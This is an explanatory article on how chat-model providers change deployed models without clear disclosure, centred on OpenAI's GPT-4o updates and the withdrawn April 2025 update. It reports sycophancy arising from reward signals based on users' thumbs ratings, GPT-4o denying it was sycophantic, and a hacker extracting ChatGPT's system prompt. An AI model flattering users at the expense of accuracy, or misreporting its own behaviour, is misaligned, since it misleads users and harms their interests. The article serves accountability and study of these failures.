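# Unannounced personality updates to chat models and the lag in documenting them

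## What can change in a chat model after release, and which documents describe it

A chat model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a large language model that a company has trained to hold conversations and offers to the public through an app or website. Companies release new models under new names, with announcements and long technical reports, and between launches they also alter the models that people are already using. Some of these changes affect a model's personality, so a user who selects the same model may find it warmer, wordier or more flattering than it was a week earlier.

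In the best-known case, in April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users or agreed with them at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. OpenAI conceded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had not proactively announced the update and that its release notes had contained too little information about it. Whether outsiders can learn of such a change depends partly on the company's candour, but also on which part of the product changed and whether any regular document covers it.

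### Personality, capability and refusal

A chat model's personality is its typical manner across conversations, including how warm, flattering, blunt or wordy it is and how readily it disagrees. On its help page for ChatGPT's selectable personalities, OpenAI defines the term a little more narrowly, as "the style and tone ChatGPT uses when responding to you". OpenAI also says there that choosing another personality does not change what ChatGPT can do or the safety rules it follows.

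OpenAI illustrates this with sample replies to one question. A user writes that someone read their message an hour ago and asks whether they are overthinking it. Under the Efficient setting, ChatGPT replies that the user is "assuming intent from silence", that an hour is not unusual and that the user needs more data to conclude anything. Under Friendly, it answers "Probably", adds that this is not a moral failing, attributes the delay to life getting busy and suggests setting the matter aside for now. The advice is nearly the same, but a reader could easily think two different people wrote the replies.

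Capability is separate from personality. OpenAI's sample responses to a request for a simple maze game differ in the sentence that introduces the code, but the user gets a maze game either way. Whether a model refuses a dangerous request is also separate from personality, although how curtly it refuses is part of personality.

The boundary is less clear than these examples suggest, because a model's readiness to disagree affects what it tells people as well as how it sounds. OpenAI said its April 2025 update led GPT-4o to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions, and acknowledged that this raised safety concerns. A definition of personality limited to tone would exclude these effects, which were the most consequential part of the episode.

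### One message through a deployed chatbot

When a user sends ChatGPT a message, several pieces of software handle it before a reply appears, and the company can change each one separately. In *Silent Updates*, a study of changes that providers make without public disclosure, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort the possible changes into three layers. Model-layer changes affect the trained model itself. System-layer changes affect the components around it, such as instructions, filters and routing. Surface-layer changes include differences between the chat app and the service that programmers use.

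In ChatGPT, a message may first go to a router, software that selects which model will answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the router introduced with GPT-5, which chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as how often users switched models, and once a user reached a usage limit, a smaller model took over. Two models rarely have quite the same manner, so a new routing rule can change the tone of replies even if no model changes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a routing change on 3 October 2025. OpenAI had been sending the sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to reasoning models. It would now send them to an updated version of the fast model, GPT-5 Instant,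 when the user had selected automatic routing or a non-reasoning model.

The provider places a system prompt before the conversation that the selected model receives. This prompt contains standing instructions in ordinary language, which the provider can rewrite without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality*, a guide for programmers, presents such instructions as a way to set tone, level of detail and style. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who follows system prompts on his weblog, noted that on 19 November 2025 Anthropic added an instruction about rude users to the prompts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were already released. It says that Claude need not apologise to such users and can insist on kindness. In April 2025, OpenAI used a prompt edit as a stopgap before restoring the older model. OpenAI later wrote in the GPT-5 card that prompts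 are easy to modify but affect output less than further training does.

The model may also receive material about the user, such as saved memories, custom instructions and passages from earlier chats. According to OpenAI's help page, a saved preference for serious, professional replies can override the personality the user has selected. OpenAI also reported in May 2025 that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Memory therefore complicates comparisons between users, and it can complicate comparisons over time. In May 2026 OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5.5 Instant, the default in ChatGPT. According to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026), the new model produced fewer emojis and follow-up questions, and for paying subscribers it also drew more on past chats, files and email. A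 subscriber who noticed a different tone that week could not easily have told whether it came from the model's new style or from its greater use of personal material.

The model itself is a very large set of numbers called weights. A company first trains the model to predict text, then shapes its behaviour in post-training. OpenAI describes two steps in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover things such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the balance among them influences the model's manner.

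Suppose, for example, that a frank reply scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 80 percent of the total and approval for 20 percent, the frank reply scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.66. With equal weights, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65, and training would push the model towards flattery without anyone having instructed it to flatter. Real training is far more complicated than a sum of two terms, but it is also sensitive to weighting. In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates focused on personality and helpfulness. Each involved new post-training, which gave the company an opportunity to adjust the weights.

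Safety classifiers, separate programs that screen questions or replies for prohibited content, can also intervene. Abraham and Bucknall point out that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies a content filter by default and OpenAI's own service for programmers does not, so the same GPT-5 model behaves differently in the two places. In a *Changelog* entry of 3 September 2026, OpenAI warned programmers that checks on its GPT-6 Astra model could even stop a conversation for review. A stricter classifier doesn't change the model's own manner, but users who meet more refusals and interruptions may well say the model has turned cold.

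### Names, aliases and snapshots

One name can cover several chat models. On 7 October 2026 OpenAI introduced "GPT-6" in the chat section of ChatGPT. Most paid plans got GPT-6 Sol, while the Free and Go plans got GPT-6 Luna, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. A model can also change without getting a new name. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI altered GPT-5.5 Instant to make it more natural in conversation and less given to long or bulleted replies, and the release note listed no option to keep the earlier version. By contrast, when GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant on 5 May, the new name signalled the change, and paying users could keep the old model for a time, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

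A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, usually identified by a date, as in gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias is a stable name that the provider can switch from one snapshot to another. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the alias deepseek-chat while the model behind it went through ten documented releases in nineteen months, by Abraham and Bucknall's count. Anthropic and Google also tell programmers that the snapshots behind their aliases change. Of the nine providers in the study, only two published a central list of the current snapshot behind each alias.

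Snapshots and aliases mostly concern people who reach a model through the API (application programming interface), which lets programmers send it requests from their own software. Programmers who need consistent behaviour can request a snapshot by its identifier. People who use the chat app cannot, and none of the seven providers in the study that run both an API and a chat app disclosed which dated snapshot was serving the app. OpenAI provides an alias, chat-latest, that tracks the model used in the app. OpenAI's *chat-latest* documentation page recommends snapshots for keeping behaviour consistent but lists no dated snapshot for this model.

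Even that alias is an imperfect substitute for the app. Since October 2026 OpenAI has described it as the latest model for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users, so a researcher who tests it is presumably not testing what free users get. An API test also misses changes to the app's system prompt. Anthropic states that its prompt updates for the Claude apps do not apply to the API.

### The documents

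Developers describe their models in seven kinds of document, which differ in their readers and in the event that usually prompts a new one.

| Document | Main readers | Usual trigger | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Researchers, developers choosing a model | Release of a model | Intended uses, limits, test results |
| System card | Researchers, regulators, business customers | Major launch | Test results for the model and the product around it |
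| Addendum | Readers of the original card | New variant, feature or test | Results added to an existing card |
| Release notes | App users | A change the company decides to announce | Short dated entries |
| Changelog | Programmers | A change to the API | Running list of models, functions and prices |
| Published system prompt | Users, outside analysts | New model or new wording | Text of the standing instructions |
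| Behaviour specification | The public, the developer's own staff | Revision of the developer's aims | How models ought to behave |

The model card is the oldest form in the table. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in 2019 as a short, standard report to accompany a trained model, and system cards grew out of the same effort. Developers tie system cards closely to launches. OpenAI said in 2025 that it published them for "big new launches", and Anthropic describes the contents of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 as "pre-deployment evaluations". A card may change after publication without recording any change in the model. For example, the revisions listed at the front of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 replaced a chart, corrected a statement about training data and added a section on a further test. New measurements of an updated model would belong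 in an addendum, which exists only if the developer decides to run the tests and publish them.

Smaller changes appear in release notes, which are brief and seldom contain figures. In a typical one-sentence entry, from 16 March 2026, OpenAI reported that it had improved the "follow-up tone" of GPT-5.3 Instant and reduced teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe". Users learn from the company which way the model changed, but not by how much.

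Changelogs are written for programmers and tend to be even drier. (A document's title doesn't always show which type it is. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* cover the API and programmers' tools, and there is a separate page for app users.) OpenAI's changelog lists new versions behind chat-latest on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026, but none of the four entries describes how the model's behaviour differs. The release notes for app users described the May update's new conversational style, while a programmer who read only the changelog would have known only that the alias pointed to the latest model.

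Anyone can compare the old and new wording of a published system prompt. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026) includes an entry dated 9 November 2026, nine months after that model's release, so Anthropic publishes prompts after launch as well. However, Anthropic explains in *System prompts* that for current models it publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions that it does not publish.

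Routers and classifiers have no regular, dedicated document. System cards may describe them at launch, as the GPT-5 card did, and later changes appear in release notes or changelogs if the company chooses to mention them. Abraham and Bucknall observe a similar imbalance in regulation, where current obligations apply mainly to the model's weights, although many changes happen in the system around them.

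A behaviour specification states how a developer intends its models to behave, but readers can easily mistake it for evidence of how they do behave. OpenAI calls its own, the Model Spec, a "living document outlining intended model behavior". OpenAI revised it on 18 August 2026, among other things to clarify how assistants should handle false premises. The revision recorded a change in the company's aims, but did not show that any model had begun to behave differently. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April 2025 update, but the company's pre-release checks included no test dedicated to it.

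A card, by contrast, contains measurements. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reported sycophancy scores on a fixed set of test conversations, where lower is better. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, and gpt-5-main, the fast model that succeeded it, scored 0.052. In early trials on real traffic, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying ones. These figures are much better evidence than a statement of intent, but OpenAI designed the test itself and had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, so the training partly aimed at a good result on a similar measure. OpenAI also cautions that its comparison figures for live models come from their latest versions and may differ from those published at launch, and Abraham and Bucknall could not match the label gpt-5-main to any dated snapshot.

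## When an update counts as silent: GPT-4o from August 2024 to March 2025

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update in two ways. In the main text of their August 2026 preprint, it is a change that "materially affects user-facing behavior without corresponding public disclosure". By this definition, an update is not silent if it comes with public documentation, versioning information or a fresh evaluation. The table of definitions they used to score companies is stricter about disclosure, which must link the change to a specific named version and an effective date.

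An update can be silent under one wording but not the other. Suppose a company changes its assistant and a few days later posts the sentence "We've made some improvements". The update isn't silent under the looser wording, since the post is public documentation of a sort, but it is silent under the stricter one because the post contains neither a version nor a date. The stricter wording also omits "materially", so even a trivial undisclosed change would count. A workable test takes one element from each and treats an update as silent if it materially affects what users experience and no public disclosure ties it to a named version and a date.

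"Materially" is still vague. Abraham and Bucknall criticise regulators for relying on phrases such as "material change" without behavioural thresholds, yet their own definition uses the same word. They sketch a remedy in which a company would have to update its documentation once replies to a large, fixed set of prompts had drifted past a set threshold. But they don't settle on a figure for the threshold, and they concede that deciding which behaviours matter is a normative choice. Neither definition depends on motive, so a company could make a silent update without wishing to hide anything. Abraham and Bucknall treat missing disclosure as a fact about what outsiders can see and say it is not evidence of deceptive intent.

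### Five entries and four questions

A yes-or-no definition also hides large differences between notices. Four questions bring them out:

- Did the company announce the change?
- When did it do so, relative to the change itself?
- Did the notice describe how the model's behaviour had changed?
- Did it offer any evidence?

Between August 2024 and March 2025, OpenAI posted five entries about general updates to GPT-4o in its Model Release Notes. (Separate entries cover features built on the model, such as scheduled tasks.)

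| Entry | OpenAI's wording on manner | Announced? | When? | Behaviour described? | Evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2024 | None | Yes | Late, by up to about a week | No | Mentions experiments and feedback, no figures |
| 3 September 2024 | None | Yes | Same day | Only handling of files and memory | None |
| 20 November 2024 | Writing "more natural, audience-aware" | Yes | Start date not given | Partly | None |
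| 29 January 2025 | "a bit more enthusiastic in its emoji usage" | Yes | Start date not given | Yes, for emoji | Names capability tests without scores, nothing on emoji |
| 27 March 2025 | "slightly more concise and clear", fewer emojis | Yes | Start date not given | Yes, for several traits | Early testers' impressions, no figures |

OpenAI announced all of these updates, so the first question doesn't separate them, and the second separates them only a little. The September entry is the only one from which a user could date the change exactly, because OpenAI wrote that it had made the change "today". The November entry is also incomplete about who received the update, since OpenAI wrote that it was for users on all paid plans and did not mention anyone else.

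The entries described the model's manner more fully over time, from no mention in August to several traits in March. In the September entry, OpenAI reported that the model was better at using uploaded files and at storing key parts of a conversation in memory, but did not mention tone. The tone may not have changed, or it may have changed without anyone at OpenAI thinking it worth mentioning. Readers can't tell which, because OpenAI did not report in any of the five entries that a trait had stayed the same.

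OpenAI's documentation of these updates is weakest on evidence. In January 2025 it named five standard tests of image understanding, science, mathematics and general knowledge and claimed gains on them, but gave no scores. It also gave no figure for the change in emoji use, and invited users to "let us know what you think".

OpenAI did not name a dated snapshot in any of the entries. If a "specific named version" must be a snapshot, as Abraham and Bucknall's distinction between product families and fixed versions suggests, each of the five updates that materially changed users' experience was silent under the stricter wording. Under the looser wording, none was silent once its entry had appeared. Neither wording distinguishes the August entry, which doesn't describe the model's behaviour, from the March entry, which describes it in several paragraphs.

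### August 2024

On Monday 12 August 2024, OpenAI posted on the official ChatGPT account on X that a new GPT-4o model had been in ChatGPT "since last week". The model had therefore been answering users for between a day and a week. OpenAI gave no exact starting date in the post or in the release note, which came later, according to the technology news site VentureBeat.

According to VentureBeat, users had remarked before the announcement that GPT-4o seemed to be behaving differently, and better. Technology journalist Ryan Morrison had already written about the suspicion in a Tom's Guide article, *Did OpenAI just give ChatGPT a secret upgrade?* (2024). He found ChatGPT faster and more creative. When he asked for changes to a to-do app he was building, it now printed the whole block of code every time, whereas before it had cut long answers short and left him to paste in the new parts. Morrison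 warned that he was relying purely on his own experience and could not be certain there had been an upgrade.

Morrison correctly suspected that ChatGPT's model had changed, but he thought the new model was gpt-4o-2024-08-06, a snapshot OpenAI had just released for programmers. In his follow-up, Tom's Guide's *I called it!* (2024), he reported that the chat model was a different one and that it refused requests less often. One correct suspicion is weak evidence that users can reliably detect updates, because few people write articles about suspecting a change that didn't happen. It does show that the August change was noticeable. OpenAI also wrote that experiments had found users tended to prefer the new version, which suggests that they could notice a difference.

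OpenAI had not described the update, so users guessed at what had changed. One claimed on X that the model had a new step-by-step method of reasoning. VentureBeat repeated the claim in a headline, then corrected the article on 13 August after an OpenAI spokesperson denied it and said the user's prompt could have triggered the behaviour. A short description on the day of release would probably have made the correction unnecessary. Morrison saw a theory that ChatGPT was running a larger, unannounced "GPT-4o Large", but doubted it. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just got a surprise update* (2024) reports that others wondered about Strawberry, the code name of a rumoured OpenAI project. Some users thought the change was barely noticeable.

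The release note opened with a stock phrase from app updates, "Bug fixes and performance improvements", in quotation marks. OpenAI wrote that it would like to explain exactly how the replies differed, but that working out how to "granularly benchmark and communicate" improvements in behaviour was an area of research. It described the work behind the update only as adding good data, removing bad data and trying new research methods. Digital Trends' *There’s something strange about the latest update to ChatGPT* (2024) treated this as a refusal to specify what had changed. TechRadar wrote more mildly that users would just have to trust the company.

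### Was describing the change really a research problem?

OpenAI's explanation covers both measuring a change in behaviour and telling people about it. Some traits are difficult to measure. Nobody can count warmth directly, and a slight shift in how often a model disagrees might show up only over thousands of conversations. Interconnects' *Character training*, an essay on how developers give models a personality, offers OpenAI some support on measurement. It describes the community of users as extremely far from having clear ways to measure such differences, and expresses doubt that even the large public sites where people vote between models could detect them.

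OpenAI could describe a change in the model's behavior without an advance in research, and five months later it did so in its January entry on emoji. It could have counted the emoji in a thousand replies from each version, but it published the observation without a count. In March it went further and listed several of early testers' impressions under the heading "Fuzzy" improvements. To them, the model seemed better at grasping what a user meant, and its answers seemed less cluttered. By its own account, OpenAI also had "qualitative feedback" in August 2024. If such impressions were good enough to publish in March, some of that feedback could have gone into the August note.

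OpenAI could reasonably reply that emoji and length are surface features, and that the August model may not have differed in any single way that a tester could name. People could prefer an update that combines many small adjustments overall, and even its makers might not know why. OpenAI has described its work in roughly those terms. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) cites an earlier statement in which the company called model updates an "artisanal, multi-person effort" and complained that it had too few methods for tracking and communicating subtle improvements.

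That reply might excuse the missing description, but it doesn't excuse the missing date. Even without better benchmarks, OpenAI could have told users about the new model on the day it arrived, as it showed three weeks later with the September entry. It could also have given the chat model a dated identifier like those it was already giving programmers.

By the following spring, even the missing descriptions were harder to excuse. In its account of 2 May 2025, OpenAI listed personality among the things it tested before release, and wrote that its own experts spent significant time talking to each new model to judge how it felt. A company that does this has findings it could report, if only in words. *Character training* suggests two less flattering reasons why developers might keep quiet. Models may change too fast for documentation to seem worthwhile, and a detailed account of a model's character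 might help competitors copy it. These are conjectures about the industry, not evidence that either reason influenced OpenAI in August.

### An alias that followed the app

Programmers got more definite information than app users did. With the August model, OpenAI introduced an alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, for using ChatGPT's current version of GPT-4o through the API. Two days after the announcement, according to Digital Trends, OpenAI described it on its Models page as a "dynamic model continuously updated" to match the app. The page also listed technical limits, including a maximum of 16,384 tokens (pieces of words) per reply, roughly four times that of the older GPT-4o. The higher limit is consistent with Morrison's complete blocks of code, although it applied to the API and he was using the app.

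OpenAI was now running two models called GPT-4o, and it advised programmers to use gpt-4o-2024-08-06 rather than chatgpt-4o-latest for most purposes. Aidan McLau, a developer, asked on X for an explanation. Michelle Pokrass, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, answered that the company had optimised chatgpt-4o-latest for chat, and the dated snapshot for programmers' needs such as following instructions and calling functions in other software. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that the version in ChatGPT might differ from the one in the API. Anyone reading test results for "GPT-4o" that month needed to know which of the two the tester had used.

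Outsiders could use the alias to track the chat model by sending it the same questions week after week. Once OpenAI pointed the alias at a new version, however, they could no longer use it to reach the old one, so they could compare the two only if somebody had saved the earlier replies. Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, called it risky to build software on the alias because it tended to change without warning. The alias also cost more than regular GPT-4o, at $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10.

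OpenAI later scheduled chatgpt-4o-latest for removal from the API. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* (2025) gives the date as 16 February 2026, while *Deprecation notice*, a list on OpenAI's developer forum, gives 17 February.

### March 2025, an announced update

OpenAI handled the update of 27 March 2025 better than the one in August. It posted a list of improvements on X, ending with "Fewer emojis", and published a release notes entry with the same date. It also told programmers that it had updated chatgpt-4o-latest and planned to bring the improvements to a date-stamped model in the coming weeks. Willison was still dissatisfied, because he thought the news belonged in the API changelog more than on X, and OpenAI had not added anything to the changelog since 20 March.

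He also noted that the new version had gone straight to second place on LM Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard entry added a date to the alias, which identified the version more precisely than OpenAI's release note did.

Users on OpenAI's community forum disagreed about the result. One wrote that the company had done something special this time. Another, who had been writing a story with ChatGPT, found the next day that "everything was changed" and asked whether they could go back to the previous day's model. The announcement had come at the same time as the change, and app users had no dated snapshot to return to.

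On 27 April, two days after OpenAI released its April update to GPT-4o, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) reproduces the post in full. The previous update in the release notes is dated 27 March. Its entry covered coding, formatting, creativity, brevity and emoji, but did not mention flattery or excessive agreement.

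It is uncertain whether the March version was more sycophantic. The main reason to think so is that Altman referred to updates in the plural. Al-Sibai's *Sam Altman Admits That New OpenAI Updates Made ChatGPT’s Personality Insufferable* offers some support, since it says Altman's post followed "weeks of user complaints", which would be impossible if the trouble had begun with an update two days old. However, Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s ‘Annoying’ Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* says the same complaints had lasted days.

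OpenAI's formal explanation of 2 May also casts doubt on an undisclosed change in March. The company blamed only the April update and wrote that it had returned users to the previous version, whose responses it called "more balanced". If the release notes are complete, that was the March version, which Altman had apparently counted as part of the problem. The two statements are compatible if the March version flattered users somewhat and the April version did so much more, but OpenAI's account gave no sycophancy figures for either. The chief executive's informal post is a good reason to suspect an undisclosed change in March, but it does not prove that there was one.

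The favourable signs OpenAI had in March are not conclusive either. Early testers liked the model and voters on LM Arena ranked it highly, but people may like being flattered. Kelsey Piper, a journalist quoted by Nolan, guessed that more flattering answers probably win when users compare two replies side by side, but that the same users come to hate the flattery once it is everywhere. OpenAI conceded in May that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. The only evidence OpenAI cited in the August 2024 note has the same weakness, since it was that users tended to prefer the new version.

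### Can an announced update be silent about one trait?

If Altman was right about March, OpenAI announced an update and described several changes in the model's manner, but left out the one that soon mattered most. Under the looser of Abraham and Bucknall's wordings, whether that counts as silent depends on the word "corresponding". A note about emoji is public disclosure, but it doesn't correspond to an increase in flattery. Read this way, the definition applies to each material change within an update, so the increase in sycophancy could count as silent even though OpenAI announced the update.

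An update should count as silent only if the developer fails to mention a change in a trait that materially affects users and that the developer had reason to examine. A language model has indefinitely many behaviours, and a new round of training probably changes a great number of them. If every unmentioned change counted, all updates would be silent and the word would be useless for telling them apart.

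Sycophancy meets both criteria. OpenAI had singled it out in its Model Spec, where, according to Nolan, the company warned that sycophancy "erodes trust". In May 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Critics were therefore not choosing the trait in hindsight. By comparison, a slight change in how often the model uses semicolons could go unreported without giving anyone serious grounds for complaint.

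OpenAI had no dedicated test for sycophancy, so it may not have known that GPT-4o had become more sycophantic when it wrote the March entry. That affects how much blame the company deserves but not what users could learn from the entry, and neither of Abraham and Bucknall's wordings requires that a company knew what it was leaving out. A notice can even be more misleading when the company doesn't know about a change. OpenAI described GPT-4o in the March entry as more "intuitive, creative, and collaborative", and a user who noticed the model agreeing more could easily have taken that for the promised collaboration.

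Outsiders cannot even be sure how many updates such questions apply to. OpenAI counted five major updates by May 2025, but its release notes list six general updates to the model up to 25 April, the five in the table and the April one. OpenAI did not name its five, so it is unclear which entry it left out, or whether the two counts cover the same set of changes. Abraham and Bucknall suggest that researchers could one day measure the gap in disclosure as the ratio of the changes a company makes to the behavioural changes it documents. That ratio requires a count of changes, and OpenAI has given two different counts for GPT-4o's first year.

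## The April 2025 GPT-4o update and its withdrawal

The release notes list six general updates to GPT-4o, and OpenAI withdrew only the one dated 25 April 2025. OpenAI published two explanations of it within about a week, and employees later told journalists how the company had chosen it. Outsiders therefore know much more about this update than about the five before it.

### From rollout to rollback

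OpenAI began sending the new version to users on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. On Friday, Altman wrote on X, "we updated GPT-4o today! improved both intelligence and personality". By Saturday, The Decoder had reported that he admitted the model still "glazes too much" (slang for heaping praise on someone) and promised a fix.

Complaints spread over the weekend. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Willison (2025) cited a Reddit user's plan to sell "shit on a stick", which ChatGPT called "genius" and, according to the user, worth an investment of $30,000. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported that another user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Their New York Times investigation was based on interviews with more than 40 current and former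 OpenAI employees.

Users tend to share the most absurd exchanges, so these cases show how far the flattery could go but not how common it was. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) describes encountering it in ordinary work. When she asked for feedback on ideas for an outline, ChatGPT called her material "amazing" and "a game-changer" and praised her "great instincts". She enjoyed the praise until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated* reports that GPT-4o at first denied being sycophantic when the writer asked about it.

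OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days and had concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night the company edited the system prompt. OpenAI did not publish ChatGPT's prompts, but a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator got the model to reveal the text before and after the edit. Willison's *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025) shows the two versions side by side. In the old prompt OpenAI instructed the model to try to "match the user’s vibe", and in the new one to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

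The "vibe" instruction briefly looked like the cause. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI had written that the company launched the update with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". According to a later note by Willison, OpenAI then confirmed that this line was not to blame, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. If OpenAI had published its prompts, anyone could have checked when the line first appeared. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive cited by The Decoder, thought a prompt edit would have limited effect because flattery learned in training becomes part of the model's weights.

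On Monday 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Free users had it back overnight and paying users were due to get it later on Tuesday, so a subscriber who received the update on Thursday could have been using it for five days. In its release notes for 29 April, OpenAI attributed the reversal to "overly agreeable responses (sycophancy)". It published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, late that night, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Willison called the post "relatively thin" but was much happier with the fuller account of 2 May, which he compared to a good report on a service outage.

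OpenAI staff called the withdrawn version HH and the restored March version GG. OpenAI described the restored version's responses as "more balanced", but Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among the sycophantic versions that Altman had complained about. They report that OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Their reporting makes it more likely that the March version was sycophantic too, although they give no scores for either version.

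### The cause OpenAI gave

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, including some to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the model's sycophancy when combined with the others. The company's main example was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

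A hypothetical example shows how two new signals can each seem safe alone but cause harm together. Suppose a user asks whether to spend their savings on opening a café, and the model drafts a candid reply and a flattering one. The primary signal scores the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. A new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores them 0.5 and 0.9. A second new signal, which rewards replies similar to ones the user has liked before, scores them 0.4 and 0.8. Each new signal has half the weight of the primary one.

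| Signals in use (invented figures) | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 0.80 | 0.50 | Candid |
| Primary and thumbs | 0.80 + 0.25 = 1.05 | 0.50 + 0.45 = 0.95 | Candid |
| Primary and similarity | 0.80 + 0.20 = 1.00 | 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90 | Candid |
| All three | 0.80 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 1.25 | 0.50 + 0.45 + 0.40 = 1.35 | Flattering |

In this example, the candid reply leads by 0.3 on the primary signal, and each added signal cuts that lead by 0.2. With only one added, the candid reply still leads by 0.1, so an engineer who tested them one at a time would have approved both. With both added, the flattering reply leads by 0.1. The primary signal is unchanged, but its share of the total weight has fallen to half. OpenAI has not published its real signals or weights, and it listed memory among the changes without describing it as a reward.

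Training on thumbs ratings is risky because users are rating replies that may flatter them. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Developers usually train a reward model (a program that scores replies) on people's preferences between pairs of answers. A thumbs rating concerns a single answer, so OpenAI would have needed a reward model that predicts whether a user will click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Lambert suspects that the thumbs signal was too easy to exploit, and says that reinforcement learning always optimizes the simplest of several rewards. If praise reliably wins thumbs-up ratings, the model will learn to praise more.

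OpenAI's two explanations differ a little on how new its use of thumbs ratings was. On 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it taught its models with signals such as these ratings, as though this were routine. On 2 May, it wrote that the April update had introduced an "additional reward signal" based on them. The statements could both be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings differently, for instance to choose training examples. Willison took the later post to mean that thumbs data had influenced the model in this way for the first time, which surprised him because OpenAI had been collecting it for a couple of years.

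OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and it agrees with employees who told the New York Times that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But because they worked for OpenAI, their account isn't independent confirmation. Training the model with and without the thumbs signal would test the explanation directly, but OpenAI reported no such comparison.

### What the pre-release checks could detect

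OpenAI put the update through offline evaluations, safety evaluations, trials with a small group of users, and hands-on testing by its own experts.

In an offline evaluation, a company runs the model on prepared questions and scores its answers. OpenAI's covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Results on the existing behaviour tests were generally good. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, so the model could become much more flattering without its scores falling. OpenAI could have had such a test, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

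OpenAI's safety evaluations could stop a launch, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users, not flattery of ordinary ones. OpenAI also tested answers to questions on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health, and might have noticed if the model became recklessly agreeable there. Its researchers were studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block a release.

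The small trials were A/B tests, in which the company gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Like the favourable signs in March, these measures could not separate usefulness from flattery, and thumbs ratings had also been used to train the update. A model trained on thumbs ratings will probably do well in a trial that counts them, even if its answers are no better, so OpenAI had less independent evidence than one might expect from the number of checks.

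In the hands-on tests, which OpenAI informally called "vibe checks", its experts could notice faults that nobody had defined in advance. But the experts gave opinions rather than scores, and OpenAI had no rule requiring it to act on those opinions.

### The testers' objection

OpenAI said that some testers had indicated the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but that sycophancy "wasn’t explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

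Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

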